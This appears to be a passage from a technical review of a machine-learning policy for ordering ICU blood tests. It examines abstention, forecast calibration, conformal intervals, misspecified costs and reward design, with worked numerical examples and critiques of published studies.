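The software can abstain from making a recommendation when a patient is too unlike those in the training data. It can measure this by, for example, the distance between the patient's record and the nearest records in the training set. If the developer sets the limit at the 99th percentile of distances among held-out patients from the original hospital, the software will abstain for about 1% of similar patients and, if this measure works, for a larger share of patients who differ from them.

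ExOSITO's propensity constraint doesn't detect patients unlike any in the data. The propensity model can still assign a high probability to a common order for such a patient, because it outputs probabilities for every patient.

A distance measure would also fail to flag patients with hardly any results, because filling in their missing values with averages makes them look typical. ExOSITO would therefore need a second condition based on real measurements. For example, it could give no advice on INR unless the record contains an INR result from the last 48 hours. That condition would also interrupt the INR loop, provided clinicians returned to their own judgement when the advice stopped.

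The second Epic model uses a simple rule of this kind. On Epic's advice, the four health systems disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores varied too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at each site.

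At Michigan, where the software abstained most, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining sepsis cases caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that they needed no alert, but a hospital should still ask how often the software abstains, how well it does when it gives advice, and what happens to the patients it abstains on.

When an ordering policy makes no recommendation, a clinician could easily take a blank space beside "lactate" to mean that the patient doesn't need the test. The screen should state that the software has no recommendation and that the clinician should order as usual.

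## Miscalibrated forecasts

ExOSITO's forecast model predicts a single number for each measurement and hour, such as a haemoglobin of 8.0 g/dL at noon tomorrow. Whether that patient needs a blood count also depends on how far below 8.0 the real result could be. A policy that relies on a forecast with understated uncertainty can skip tests patients need, even in the hospital that supplied its training data.

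### Calibration and how to measure it

A probability forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. Among patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. If p̂ is the stated risk, and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, then for every value p:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

To draw a reliability curve, an analyst groups patients by predicted risk and plots the share of each group who had the event against the group's average predicted risk. If the forecast is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal show that the forecast underestimates the risk.

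AUROC can't detect miscalibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 140,473 ICU stays and tested its forecasts of death in the unit within 48 hours. The AUROC was 0.798, but the average predicted risk was 0.23%, while 2.6% of patients died. Part of the gap arises because each forecast counts a death only if it happens before a particular vital sign crosses a set value. Even so, anyone who read the output as the risk of death would underestimate that risk by a factor of about 11 on average.

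For a quantity such as haemoglobin, the forecast can give an interval. A 90% prediction interval is calibrated if it contains the actual result 90% of the time, and the share of results it contains is called its coverage. Coverage doesn't distinguish results below the interval from results above it, so an interval with 90% coverage could have all its misses on the low side, where a patient may be bleeding.

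The probability integral transform checks the whole predicted distribution. For each patient, the analyst calculates the probability the forecast gave to a result at or below the actual one. If the forecast is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both 0 and 1 mean the predicted distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A cluster near only one end means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

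A low mean squared error does not guarantee that a model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated, because it compares only the central forecast with the result. Suppose two models both predict 8.0 for a group of patients whose results are normally distributed around 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.64. The first predicts a standard deviation of 0.8, and its 90% intervals cover 90% of results. The second predicts 0.4, so its 90% intervals run from 7.34 to 8.66 and cover only 59%.

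### When a test is worth ordering

Let *c* be the cost of a test, including the blood it takes, *L* the loss if a dangerous result goes unmeasured, and *p* the probability that the result is dangerous. Skipping the test has an expected loss of *pL*, and ordering it costs *c*. Ordering is better when *pL* is greater than *c*, which means:

p > c / L

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) derives a more general threshold from four separate losses, one each for ordering or skipping in a positive or negative case. The rule gives the best decision only if *p* is calibrated. As *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) points out, the calibrated probability is unknown in practice, so decision-makers use the stated one instead.

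Suppose a patient's forecast haemoglobin is 8.0 g/dL and anything below 7.0 is dangerous. If missing a dangerous value is 50 times as bad as running a test (an invented ratio, since choosing a real one is a separate problem), a test is justified when the probability of a dangerous value is above 1/50, or 2%.

| | Stated spread of 0.4 | True spread of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 8.0 to 7.0, in standard deviations | 2.5 | 1.25 |
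| Risk of a result below 7.0 | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Expected loss from skipping, in test costs | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Decision at a 2% threshold | Skip | Test |

The policy relies on the stated spread and skips the test, although the expected loss from skipping it is more than five times the cost of the test. A much smaller error would also make the policy wrongly skip the test. The risk passes 2% once the true spread exceeds 0.49, so understating the spread by a fifth is enough.

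Published errors suggest that a spread of 0.8 is realistic. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) reports errors in forecasting haemoglobin on eICU, a database of American ICU stays. Forecasts that repeated the last measured value had a mean absolute error of 0.90 g/dL and a root mean squared error of 1.24 g/dL. They reached up to a week ahead, so errors over one day should be smaller. The ratio of the two errors is 0.73, whereas normally distributed errors would give 0.80. Large errors were therefore more common than a normal distribution with the same spread would predict, so a calculation that assumes a normal distribution could understate the risk of a very low result.

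The threshold also depends on the test being accurate, its result arriving in time, and treatment then preventing the whole loss. If treatment prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%. The threshold is also correct only if the bleeding would go unnoticed without the test. If a nurse would often spot it anyway, the average loss from skipping a bleeding patient's test is less than *L*.

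The example covers only one moment, but an order covers a whole day. If the risk of a haemoglobin below 7.0 is 0.6% at each of 24 hours, the risk of at least one such hour could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the same patients are low all day, to 13%, if the hours are independent. A model therefore needs to predict how values at different hours depend on each other. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (Nie, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for six vital signs by sampling many possible futures for each patient and estimating the risk as the share in which the vital sign leaves its safe range at least once.

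### The value of information

A test has value if some possible result would change what clinicians do. Its value of information is how much knowing the result lowers the expected loss from the best decision. The test is worth ordering if this value exceeds its cost.

The threshold above assumes that clinicians do nothing without a result. They could also treat the patient straight away, which causes some harm *H* if the treatment turns out to be unnecessary. Waiting has an expected loss of *pL*, and treating has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. A perfect test avoids both losses, so its value is whichever is smaller:

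value of information = min(pL, (1 − p)H)

If *L* is 50 test costs and *H* is 10, the test is worth ordering when the risk is between 2% and 90%. Above 90%, clinicians should treat without waiting for the result.

A test can be useful even when its result is normal. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, which uses machine learning to estimate results between blood draws, cites studies in which up to 50% of routine tests came back normal and treats this as a sign of substantial overuse. In the haemoglobin example, the test would still be well worth doing even though 89% of results would be safe.

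ExOSITO's informativeness term, ΔX, rewards a test when the forecast differs from the past 48 hours, whether or not the result is uncertain. The next table compares two invented patients, using the same costs as before.

| Patient | Past average | Forecast | True spread | Predicted change | Risk below 7.0 | Value minus cost, in test costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted blood after intravenous fluid | 11.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Almost 0 | −1.0 |
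| Possible slow bleed | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 10.6% | +4.3 |

ΔX rewards testing the first patient, whose result is nearly certain to be safe, but not testing the second. The formula also has no danger limit, so it gives a predicted fall from 11.0 to 9.5 the same reward as a fall from 8.0 to 6.5.

Ji and colleagues chose this measure after clinicians told them that many ICU patients have abnormal but steady results. The clinicians found changes in the average or the extremes more informative, and were more likely to order a test when they expected its result to change. Ji and colleagues also preferred these changes to variance because they thought them more closely related to whether a value reaches a clinically meaningful threshold.

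ΔX has some merit because repeating a steady result is often wasteful. Large changes are also usually harder to predict, so a large predicted change may often come with a lot of uncertainty. ΔX also picks up some past variation by comparing extremes. If a patient's last two haemoglobins were 8.6 and 7.4 and the forecast is a flat 8.0, the average doesn't change but the maximum and minimum each differ by 0.6. Ji and colleagues plan to validate the measure. They could check whether a high ΔX for tests that clinicians ordered in the past predicted results that crossed a danger limit or led to a change in treatment.

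Developers could instead reward the expected shift in a diagnosis. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, use a large language model to generate plausible results for each possible test. They estimate how much each result would change the probability of disease, and choose the test with the largest expected change relative to its cost. They note that a test is valuable when it moves this probability across a threshold for treatment. However, they measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also counts changes that cross no threshold. A shift from 30% to 50% scores more than six times as much as one from 1% to 3%, although only the second crosses a 2% threshold.

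Rewarding a reduction in uncertainty can also penalise rare tests. If few patients in the records had a test, a model's predictions from its result will be more uncertain. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* proves that this extra uncertainty makes the test look less informative than it is. The proposed correction counts only the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited training data. An ordering policy would need a similar correction for troponin, which clinicians measure far less often than creatinine.

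### What the ExOSITO forecasts show

Ji and colleagues report no interval coverage or other measure of calibration for their forecast model. The model predicts single values without a spread, so it provides no uncertainty estimate to check. The policy's ten outputs between 0 and 1 don't provide one either. They indicate whether to order a test, not how likely a dangerous result is, so the cut-off of 0.5 is not comparable to a risk threshold such as 2%.

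On the main MIMIC-IV cohort, the forecast model had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.037 for a simple linear model.

The lower error of 0.018 in the least-tested cohort could come entirely from filled-in values. If the model predicts these almost perfectly, a one-third drop in the share of real measurements would explain the difference, even with no gain in accuracy on those measurements. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher error of 0.035 on the Swiss data to fewer missing values.

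The errors for individual variables support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Lactate, troponin and creatine kinase are in the third of variables with the lowest errors (0.0059 on average), while heart rate and blood pressure are in the third with the highest (0.0801 on average). Lactate has many more gaps to fill than heart rate, which may explain its lower error, since tomorrow's lactate is unlikely to be so much easier to predict than tomorrow's heart rate. Gaps can't be the whole explanation, because sodium is in the lowest third and creatinine in the highest, although staff measure them about equally often. Differences in how the variables are scaled may also matter.

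The remedy is to score forecasts only against values that staff measured, as Nie and colleagues did. PatchTST, the type of network that ExOSITO uses, had the largest error of the 12 trained models they compared. Those models forecast vital signs over six hours, so the ranking may differ for blood tests over a day.

Ji and colleagues also tested how much the forecast affects the policy by replacing it first with random values and then with what actually happened over the next 24 hours. The table gives the change from the policy's usual results. "Rule violations" are required tests that the policy missed plus tests that no rule required and no clinician ordered.

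| Forecast given to the policy | Cost | Rule violations | ΔX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | +50% | +43% | +3% |
| The true next 24 hours | −3% | −6% | +5% |

Ji and colleagues contradict themselves about the second row, first reporting a decrease in cost and violations and then explaining a small increase. The change is small either way, and they conclude that the forecast model is doing a "solid but not perfect job".

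The experiment with random values shows that the policy uses the forecast. But random values are implausible, and they made the policy order more tests. The dangerous error is a plausible but falsely reassuring forecast, which would probably make the policy order fewer tests.

The experiment with true futures averages over all patients, most of whom had no sudden deterioration. Suppose 2 in 100 patients deteriorate unexpectedly, and a perfect forecast would add three tests to each of their orders. The average order would grow by 0.06 tests, which is at most 1% of the six to eight tests typical in the main cohort. The average change can therefore be small even if there are serious omissions in the orders for patients who most need tests.

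### Testing the policy with plausible errors

The most likely error is a forecast that is too smooth. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures. If one patient in ten with a given record will bleed, the best forecast by this measure is a slight fall in haemoglobin for all ten.

Nie and colleagues saw a similar problem in their vital-sign forecasts. In one example patient, chosen because the error was typical, the forecast drifted back towards the average during abrupt changes in blood pressure. Errors were also about 5% larger in the 24 hours before a deterioration labelled in the dataset than in patients with no such label.

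A team can reproduce this kind of error by taking the true future and shrinking the change. If x₀ is the last measured value, x₁ a value recorded the next day, and *s* a number between 0 and 1, the altered forecast is:

x̂ = x₀ + s(x₁ − x₀)

With *s* at 1, the forecast is perfect, and with *s* at 0 it predicts no change. If a patient's haemoglobin fell from 8.6 to 6.8, setting *s* to 0.5 gives a forecast of 7.7. A clinician looking at the screen would see nothing odd about it. The test then has five steps:

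1. For each blood test, choose patients whose result became dangerous the next day, and a comparison group whose results stayed safe.
2. Run the policy with *s* at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, shrinking all the measurements together so that they remain consistent.
3. Repeat with the true change arriving 6 and 12 hours late.
4. Take the forecast model's actual errors in similar patients, add them to the true future, and run the policy again.
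5. Count the orders that disappear compared with the perfect forecast, and how many of those omitted tests had dangerous results.

If the policy stops ordering blood counts when *s* falls to 0.5, it depends heavily on a forecast that is probably too smooth. If it keeps ordering them, the last 48 hours of data are probably enough to prompt the orders. The team should agree with clinicians beforehand on how many lost orders would be unacceptable.

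Like the replay of old cases, this evaluation depends on results from tests that clinicians ordered. The recorded future also reflects the treatment the patient received, so even the "perfect" forecast can make the patient's condition look less serious than it was.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a forecast's stated risks or spreads to match outcomes in patients outside the training data. For a spread, the analyst divides each past error by the spread stated for that patient. If these ratios have a standard deviation of 2, the stated spreads are half as large as they should be, and doubling them corrects them on average. In the haemoglobin example, doubling the spread would raise the stated risk from 0.6% to 10.6%, and the policy would order the test. For risks, the analyst fits a curve that converts each stated risk into the observed frequency.

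The correction may need to vary with the forecast horizon. Before recalibration, Li and colleagues compared the average predicted risk that a vital sign would cross its training average with how often this happened. The predicted risk was 91% to 105% of the observed rate at 6 and 12 hours, but only 68% to 89% at 24 and 48 hours. The training average is not a danger limit, so these figures don't measure missed emergencies. They suggest that a model can be well calibrated for the same day but understate the risk for the next day, when ExOSITO's orders apply.

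Recalibration can't add information. If the original forecast gives a bleeding patient and a stable one the same risk, the recalibrated forecast will too. Small risks are also hard to check. Among 500 patients with a stated risk of 2%, about 10 should have a dangerous result, but even if exactly 10 do, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

Patient selection is a harder problem for an ordering policy, because analysts can calibrate forecasts only on patients whom clinicians chose to test. In the earlier lactate example, a forecast calibrated on tested patients would put the risk for untested patients at 50% instead of 6%. For tests such as creatinine, running the omitted tests on leftover blood would help. The team also has to recalibrate after any change in patients or practice, including one that the policy causes.

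### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can put an interval around the output of almost any forecast model, including one that gives single values. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside *n* patients whom the developer didn't use for training.
2. Calculate the absolute error of the forecast for each of them, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
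3. For an interval with a target coverage of 1 − α, take the error in position *k*, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

With 99 patients and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest haemoglobin error is 1.3 g/dL, a forecast of 8.0 g/dL gets an interval from 6.7 to 9.3. The errors needn't follow a normal distribution. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* gives the guaranteed coverage as at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% here.

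The guarantee requires the new patients to be exchangeable with those set aside, as if both groups had been drawn at random from the same pool. Patients from a new hospital don't meet this condition. The team should also use only one day of data per patient, or a method designed for repeated measurements.

Few researchers have applied conformal prediction to vital-sign forecasts. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) found few papers that gave prediction intervals for vital signs, and none that combined conformal prediction with a model's own uncertainty estimates. Results are encouraging for measurements that change more slowly. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), which forecasts measurements such as the volume of a brain region, three of five methods reached their target coverage only after the conformal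 adjustment. The other two had wider intervals than they needed, which the adjustment narrowed.

An ordering policy with a 2% threshold needs a lower limit that 98% of results exceed. A 90% interval is unsuitable because up to 10% of results can fall below its lower end. To find the right limit, the team sorts patients by how far their result fell below the forecast, instead of by absolute error. The policy then skips the test only if the limit is at least 7.0. This method needs at least 49 patients, but hundreds would be better, because with only 49 the limit depends entirely on the largest shortfall.

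Even then, the guarantee applies to all patients together, not specifically to those whose test the policy skips. At most 2% of all patients can have both a skipped test and a dangerous result, so if the policy skips the test for half of all patients, up to 4% of that half could have a dangerous result.

### Subgroups and patients near the threshold

*Trust Beyond Accuracy*, a study of forecasts in polymer chemistry, emphasises that conformal coverage is an average and may not hold in every subgroup. Suppose an ICU has 900 stable patients and 100 at risk of bleeding. If 90% intervals cover 94% of results for the stable patients and 54% for those at risk, overall coverage is still 90%.

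*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that even average calibration limits how often actual losses can greatly exceed expected ones, provided the loss only rises or only falls as the measurement rises. That condition is reasonable for skipping a blood count, where a lower haemoglobin is always worse. But the limit, like the calibration, holds only across all patients as a group, so the excess losses could be concentrated among those who bleed.

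The team can calculate separate intervals for each group if each has enough patients. It must define the groups by what staff know at the time of the forecast, such as recent surgery or treatment with anticoagulants, and not by later events, such as bleeding the next day.

Another option is to group patients by the forecast itself. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) applied conformal methods to predicted length of stay in Swiss ICUs. Three methods had correct coverage overall, and two of them also had correct coverage for both short and long predicted stays. For haemoglobin, this grouping would check whether intervals around a forecast of 8.0 are as reliable as those around 11.0, but it would not separate a bleeding patient from a stable one with the same forecast.

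Good coverage doesn't guarantee a good estimate of clinical risk either. Nie and colleagues' 50%, 80% and 95% intervals covered 53%, 83% and 96% of measured vital signs. But when they used the same forecasts to estimate the risk of the deterioration labelled in their dataset, the average gap between estimated risk and observed frequency was 38.5 percentage points. Deterioration occurred in about 1% of cases, so the average estimated risk must have been nearly 40%. The label wasn't defined by the six vital signs alone, so even perfect forecasts of those signs might not have predicted it well. A team therefore has to check the calibration of the exact risk that the policy uses.

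That check matters most near the decision threshold. If the threshold is 2%, stating a risk of 40% when it should be 60% doesn't change the decision, but stating 1% when it should be 3% leads to an omission. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which studies decisions that depend on the weather, makes the general point that calibration is essential where the better choice changes from one action to the other. A reliability curve for an ordering policy should therefore have several narrow groups between about 0.5% and 5%, because the usual ten equal-width groups would put all the patients in that range in the first group.

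*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) turns this idea into a formal requirement called decision calibration. Forecasts meet it if they give the correct expected loss for the decisions people will base on them. To check this for a single blood test, the team would divide patients into those the policy would test and those it would skip, and compare the average predicted risk with the observed frequency in each group. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if a forecast meets this requirement, a decision-maker who knows nothing else about its errors cannot do better than to act on it directly.

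The check is least reliable in the group whose tests the policy would skip, because clinicians probably skipped many of the same tests.

If the team can't measure the calibration error, it may still be able to set an upper limit on the error. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives a more cautious treatment threshold from such a limit, and finds that risks near 0% and 100% need the most caution. Suppose the stated risk of a low haemoglobin could be up to five percentage points too low. A patient with a stated risk of 0% might then have a true risk of 5%, and the expected loss from skipping the test would be 2.5 times the cost of the test. The cautious choice is to test everyone, so the team can't use a forecast with an error that large to justify omitting any blood counts.

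## Wrong costs and wrong objectives

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can lead to a harmful omission if the policy weighs the risk against the wrong costs. The threshold for ordering a test depends on the cost of the test and the loss from missing a dangerous result, and someone has to choose both values. Cost misspecification is a mismatch between the costs in the utility function and the harms and expenses that matter. A price can be wrong, a harm can be missing, or the formula can combine correct costs incorrectly, for example by charging separately for tests that share one blood draw.

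*medR* (2026) proposes a way to design rewards for clinical reinforcement learning. It warns that small changes in the reward weights can change a policy profoundly, and notes that no guidelines exist for designing effective rewards.

### Where price makes the decision

Ji and colleagues took their prices from clinicians and two earlier studies. Their paper lists ten prices without labels, so the table below matches them to the tests in the order the tests appear in an appendix. The match is probably right, because elsewhere they call creatinine and creatine kinase cheap, and blood gas, INR and troponin expensive.

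| Test | Price | Weight in the cost term |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial blood gas | $18.62 | 0.176 |
| INR | $18.00 | 0.170 |
| Troponin | $18.00 | 0.170 |
| Calcium profile | $12.36 | 0.117 |
| Complete blood count | $12.00 | 0.113 |
| Lactate | $10.00 | 0.094 |
| Liver profile | $9.10 | 0.086 |
| Electrolytes | $5.00 | 0.047 |
| Creatinine | $1.50 | 0.014 |
| Creatine kinase | $1.50 | 0.014 |
| All ten | $106.08 | 1 |

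With both multipliers at 1, one unit of utility is worth $106.08. Omitting a rule-required test loses a whole unit, and no test has a weight above 0.176, so at this setting a test's price can't outweigh a rule that requires it. Price matters mainly for tests that a clinician ordered but no rule required. Ordering such a test raises the score only if its information, ΔX, exceeds its weight.

These tests make up only about one in ten. The rest are rule-required tests, of which a policy that orders nothing misses an average of 6.4 a day, and tests that nobody called for, of which a policy that orders everything adds an average of 2.6 a day. Adding this small group to the rule-required tests raises the cost from 0.62 to 0.82 on the main MIMIC-IV cohort, so most of the group must be expensive tests such as blood gases.

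If β₁ is instead 1 and β₂ is 10, the cost of a blood gas, INR, troponin, calcium profile or blood count exceeds the penalty for omitting it. The policy would then score higher by omitting these tests even when a rule requires them, unless the forecast change made up the difference. Ji and colleagues tried 0, 1, 10 and 100 for each multiplier. The nonzero values put the penalty for missing a rule-required test between about $1 and about $10,600. They don't report which pair they chose for training.

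### A blood gas at $18.62 or $255

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes*, also trained a policy to choose tests for ICU patients, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They took prices from an online healthcare marketplace, which listed a blood gas at $255 and a blood count at $24. The blood gas therefore costs about 10.6 times as much as the blood count, compared with about 1.6 times in ExOSITO.

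Both prices may be correct. A marketplace lists what a patient pays, whereas a hospital that skips one test saves only the tube and the chemicals, because it still pays for the analyser and most of the staff. The developer has to decide whose costs to count.

Suppose a clinician has ordered a blood gas and a blood count for a patient with lung disease, and no rule requires either test. The forecast gives a ΔX of 0.30 for the blood gas and 0.08 for the blood count. The next table compares ExOSITO's prices with a second list that changes only the price of the blood gas, to $127.50, which is 10.6 times the price of the blood count.

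| Test | ΔX | Weight, blood gas at $18.62 | Decision | Weight, blood gas at $127.50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood gas | 0.30 | 0.176 | Order | 0.593 | Skip |
| Blood count | 0.08 | 0.113 | Skip | 0.056 | Order |

Both recommendations flip, although nothing about the blood count has changed. The test's weight halves because the ten weights must add up to 1. For the same reason, if all ten prices doubled, every weight and every recommendation would stay the same. A developer can avoid both problems by stating costs in dollars and fixing the dollar value of a unit of information.

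The value of β₂ is hard to set because ΔX isn't comparable across datasets. On the main MIMIC-IV cohort, the tests that clinicians ordered without a rule add 0.07 to ΔX and 0.20 to cost. On the Swiss data, they add 0.51 and 0.24. With β₂ at 1, these tests are on average not worth ordering in the MIMIC-IV cohort but well worth ordering in the Swiss data. Swiss clinicians are unlikely to choose tests that are seven times as informative, so differences in scaling and in the number of filled-in values probably explain much of the gap.

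### Harms without a price

ExOSITO's cost term contains only prices, which are a poor guide to blood loss. Replacing a blood gas test with creatinine and creatine kinase tests saves $15.62, but the patient may lose just as much blood. The term also leaves out the nurse's time.

The cost model accounts for delayed diagnosis only through the rules, and it gives every missed test the same penalty. Omitting a lactate test after a patient's vasopressor dose has risen by a quarter loses $106.08 of utility, and so does omitting a blood count for a stable patient on antibiotics. Ji and colleagues plan to add urgency and resource limits to the model, which would help to distinguish these cases.

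The savings are small compared with these harms. At ExOSITO's prices, the fall in cost from 0.67 to 0.66 in Boston saves about $1 per patient per day, and the fall in Bern saves about $3. Ji and colleagues estimate that training on realistic prices would save $500 to $900 a day in a hospital that runs 1,000 tests, assuming a 5% to 8% reduction. They seem to be comparing the policy with one trained on equal prices, not with clinicians.

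Spending can also be a poor proxy for medical need. In 2019, Obermeyer and others examined a widely used American algorithm that predicted patients' future healthcare costs to decide who needed extra care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. ExOSITO could repeat this error without using race as an input, because its maximum set treats past orders as evidence of need. If clinicians tended to undertest a group of patients, the utility function would penalise the policy for testing them more.

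### Tests that share a blood draw

Both ExOSITO and Chen and Zhang's method add up the prices of separate tests. Laboratories often measure creatinine, electrolytes and a liver profile from the same tube, and many blood gas machines also report lactate. Dropping creatinine from an order that still includes electrolytes therefore saves no blood. Dropping the only test on an order saves the whole draw. A more realistic cost has three parts:

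C(t) = D × (1 if the order contains any test) + Σ Vₖ × (1 if it needs tube *k*) + Σ pⱼtⱼ

D is the cost of the draw, Vₖ the cost of filling tube *k*, pⱼ the cost of running test *j*, and tⱼ is 1 if the order includes that test. If a draw costs $6 and a tube $3, a $1.50 creatinine test costs $10.50 when ordered alone but adds only $1.50 to an order that already includes electrolytes.

Assigning costs to panels instead of single values solves part of the problem. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* groups laboratory values into panels that a policy orders as units, but two panels can still share a blood draw.

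The information term has the same fault, because ExOSITO adds ΔX across tests as if each provided different information. Cheng and colleagues found signs that white cell count, creatinine and urea nitrogen provide overlapping information. If two tests would reveal the same deterioration, the utility function counts the benefit twice.

Costs also change with time. Cheng and colleagues' penalty for a repeat test drops from 0.85 one hour after the last sample to 0.02 after a day. This discourages pointless repeats, but blood loss accumulates, so drawing another tube can do more harm to a patient who is already anaemic. Neither their penalty nor ExOSITO's cost term rises as haemoglobin falls.

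### Removing the rules and changing the weights

Ji and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a system to see what it contributes. The results below compare each altered policy with the usual one.

| Change to the objective | Result |
|---|---|
| No clinical rules | Missed rule-required tests +56%, unrequested tests +11%, information −7%, cost unchanged |
| No rules for three randomly chosen tests | About 9% fewer orders for those three |
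| Clinicians' past orders used as the rules | Missed rule-required tests +34%, information −17%, cost −6% |
| No Lb term | The policy orders everything or nothing |
| Information alone | The policy orders as much as it can |
| Very high weight on cost | The policy orders nothing |

Without rules, the policy spent as much as before but got less information. Ji and colleagues describe it as avoiding blood gas, INR and troponin, but this can't be literally true of the main cohorts, because ordering all seven other tests for every patient would cost only 0.485, below the usual 0.66 in Boston and 0.52 in Bern. Either the policy still ordered some of the expensive tests, or the experiment used patients who had fewer tests.

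The formula produces all-or-nothing results because every test lowers the score when cost is weighted heavily enough, and raises it when cost has no weight. Ji and colleagues conclude that Lb is pivotal. The results also mean that the rules in this system largely determine the right amount of testing, so an error in the rules can do more damage than an error in a price.

The paper reports a ΔX of 4.52 for the information-only experiment, but the decimal point is probably in the wrong place, because a policy that orders each test with probability 0.75 scores 0.34. Anyone repeating the experiment should expect about 0.45.

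### Rewarding survival

Mortality is an alternative to prices and rules, but it is hard to link to individual blood test orders, even though it is easy to measure and clearly important. A test can save a patient only if a clinician acts on the result. Each stay also provides only one outcome for dozens of separate orders, and only about 12% of the MIMIC-IV stays ended in death.

The outcome also depends heavily on how ill the patient was to begin with. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports that, in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, a model using only information unaffected by treatment explained 70% of the variation in disability three months later. A policy rewarded for good outcomes can therefore appear successful because of the patients it is judged on. The study subtracts predicted disability from actual disability and checks whether the policy's advantage remains.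 It treats this as a stress test because the difference isn't a clean measure of the treatment's effect.

Ji and colleagues compared ExOSITO with policies trained by Chang and colleagues' earlier method, which rewards tests for improving a mortality prediction. Those policies departed from the rules and past orders 1.8 or 2.3 times per order on MIMIC-IV, against 1.16 for ExOSITO, but they were not trained to follow either. ExOSITO does about as well on the mortality-based measure without training on it, which doesn't establish Ji and colleagues' claim that mortality must be an unsuitable reward. The more expensive mortality-trained policy also scored higher on that measure, at 1.4 against 1.2 for the unconstrained ExOSITO at the same cost.

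The best argument for including mortality in the objective comes from *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, which compares two dosing policies. One minimises only pain, and the other also penalises death up to 30 days after discharge, giving it ten times the weight of pain. Among held-out patients, deaths were more common when clinicians' doses agreed more closely with the pain-only policy (correlation 0.119) and less common when they agreed more closely with the joint policy (−0.316). The two policies differed mainly in how they treated patients with many other illnesses.

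These correlations don't show that the joint policy would save lives. If it recommends unusual doses for the sickest patients, clinicians will agree with it least for the patients most likely to die anyway. Unlike blood tests, sedatives also act on the patient directly. But the same concern applies to ordering policies, because training does not discourage harms that the objective leaves out. It would be better to penalise delays in recognising treatable deterioration than to penalise death, because tests can affect those delays more directly.

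A policy can learn to gather too little information even when the outcome measure is correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model on simulated patients for whom they could calculate the best sequence of questions. The reward was the value of the final decision minus 0.03 per question. On a prescription-renewal task, they trained the model first on good examples and then on this reward. The second stage raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431 and reduced the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but it lowered the score for high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032.

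This result comes from a single training run and 60 test cases, only seven of them high-risk patients. The mechanism is still plausible, because asking less saves a little on every patient and harms only a few. A policy that orders tests and is penalized for each one has the same incentive.

### Testing the objective

A team can begin by changing the cost weights and seeing which recommendations change. Chen and Zhang did part of this. They varied how much a patient would pay for one more percentage point of survival, and reported how often their policy chose a set of tests that included a blood gas. They assumed a test every four hours, so the blood gases alone cost $1,530 a day.

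| Value of one percentage point of survival | Patients given blood gases, day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 97% | 96% |
| $10,000 | 89% | 56% |
| $5,000 | 52% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 4% | Almost 0% |

At $10,000 a point, an additional survivor is worth $1 million, and at $2,000 a point, $200,000. Two hospitals that disagreed by this much would have nearly opposite policies on blood gases. The lower rows don't show that patients can do without blood gases. In the model, a test has value only if it improves the choice between more and less intravenous fluid, but clinicians also use blood gases to adjust ventilators. Varying the weights can't reveal that benefit because the objective omits it.

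The percentages also don't identify the patients whose recommendations change, so the team should record the weight at which the recommendation flips for each patient and test. In the earlier example, the blood gas recommendation flips when β₂ reaches about 1.7, and the blood count recommendation flips at about 0.7. Clinicians can then read the records of patients whose recommendations flip within the range they consider plausible. If there are many such patients, the choice of weight is a clinical decision and needs clinical approval. The team also has to retrain the network at each weight, from several random starts, to separate the effect of the weight from chance differences between training runs.

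The team can't choose the weights by maximizing utility, because a smaller penalty raises utility even if the orders stay the same. Average performance on a fixed measure can mislead too. In a dosing task, Murphy and Saenz added a reward for informative questions and varied its weight. The model asked 1.2 questions per case at a weight of 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1, and 4.1 at 0.2. A weight of 0.1 brought the model close to the ideal of about 2.8 questions, yet the average score was slightly worse than with no such reward.

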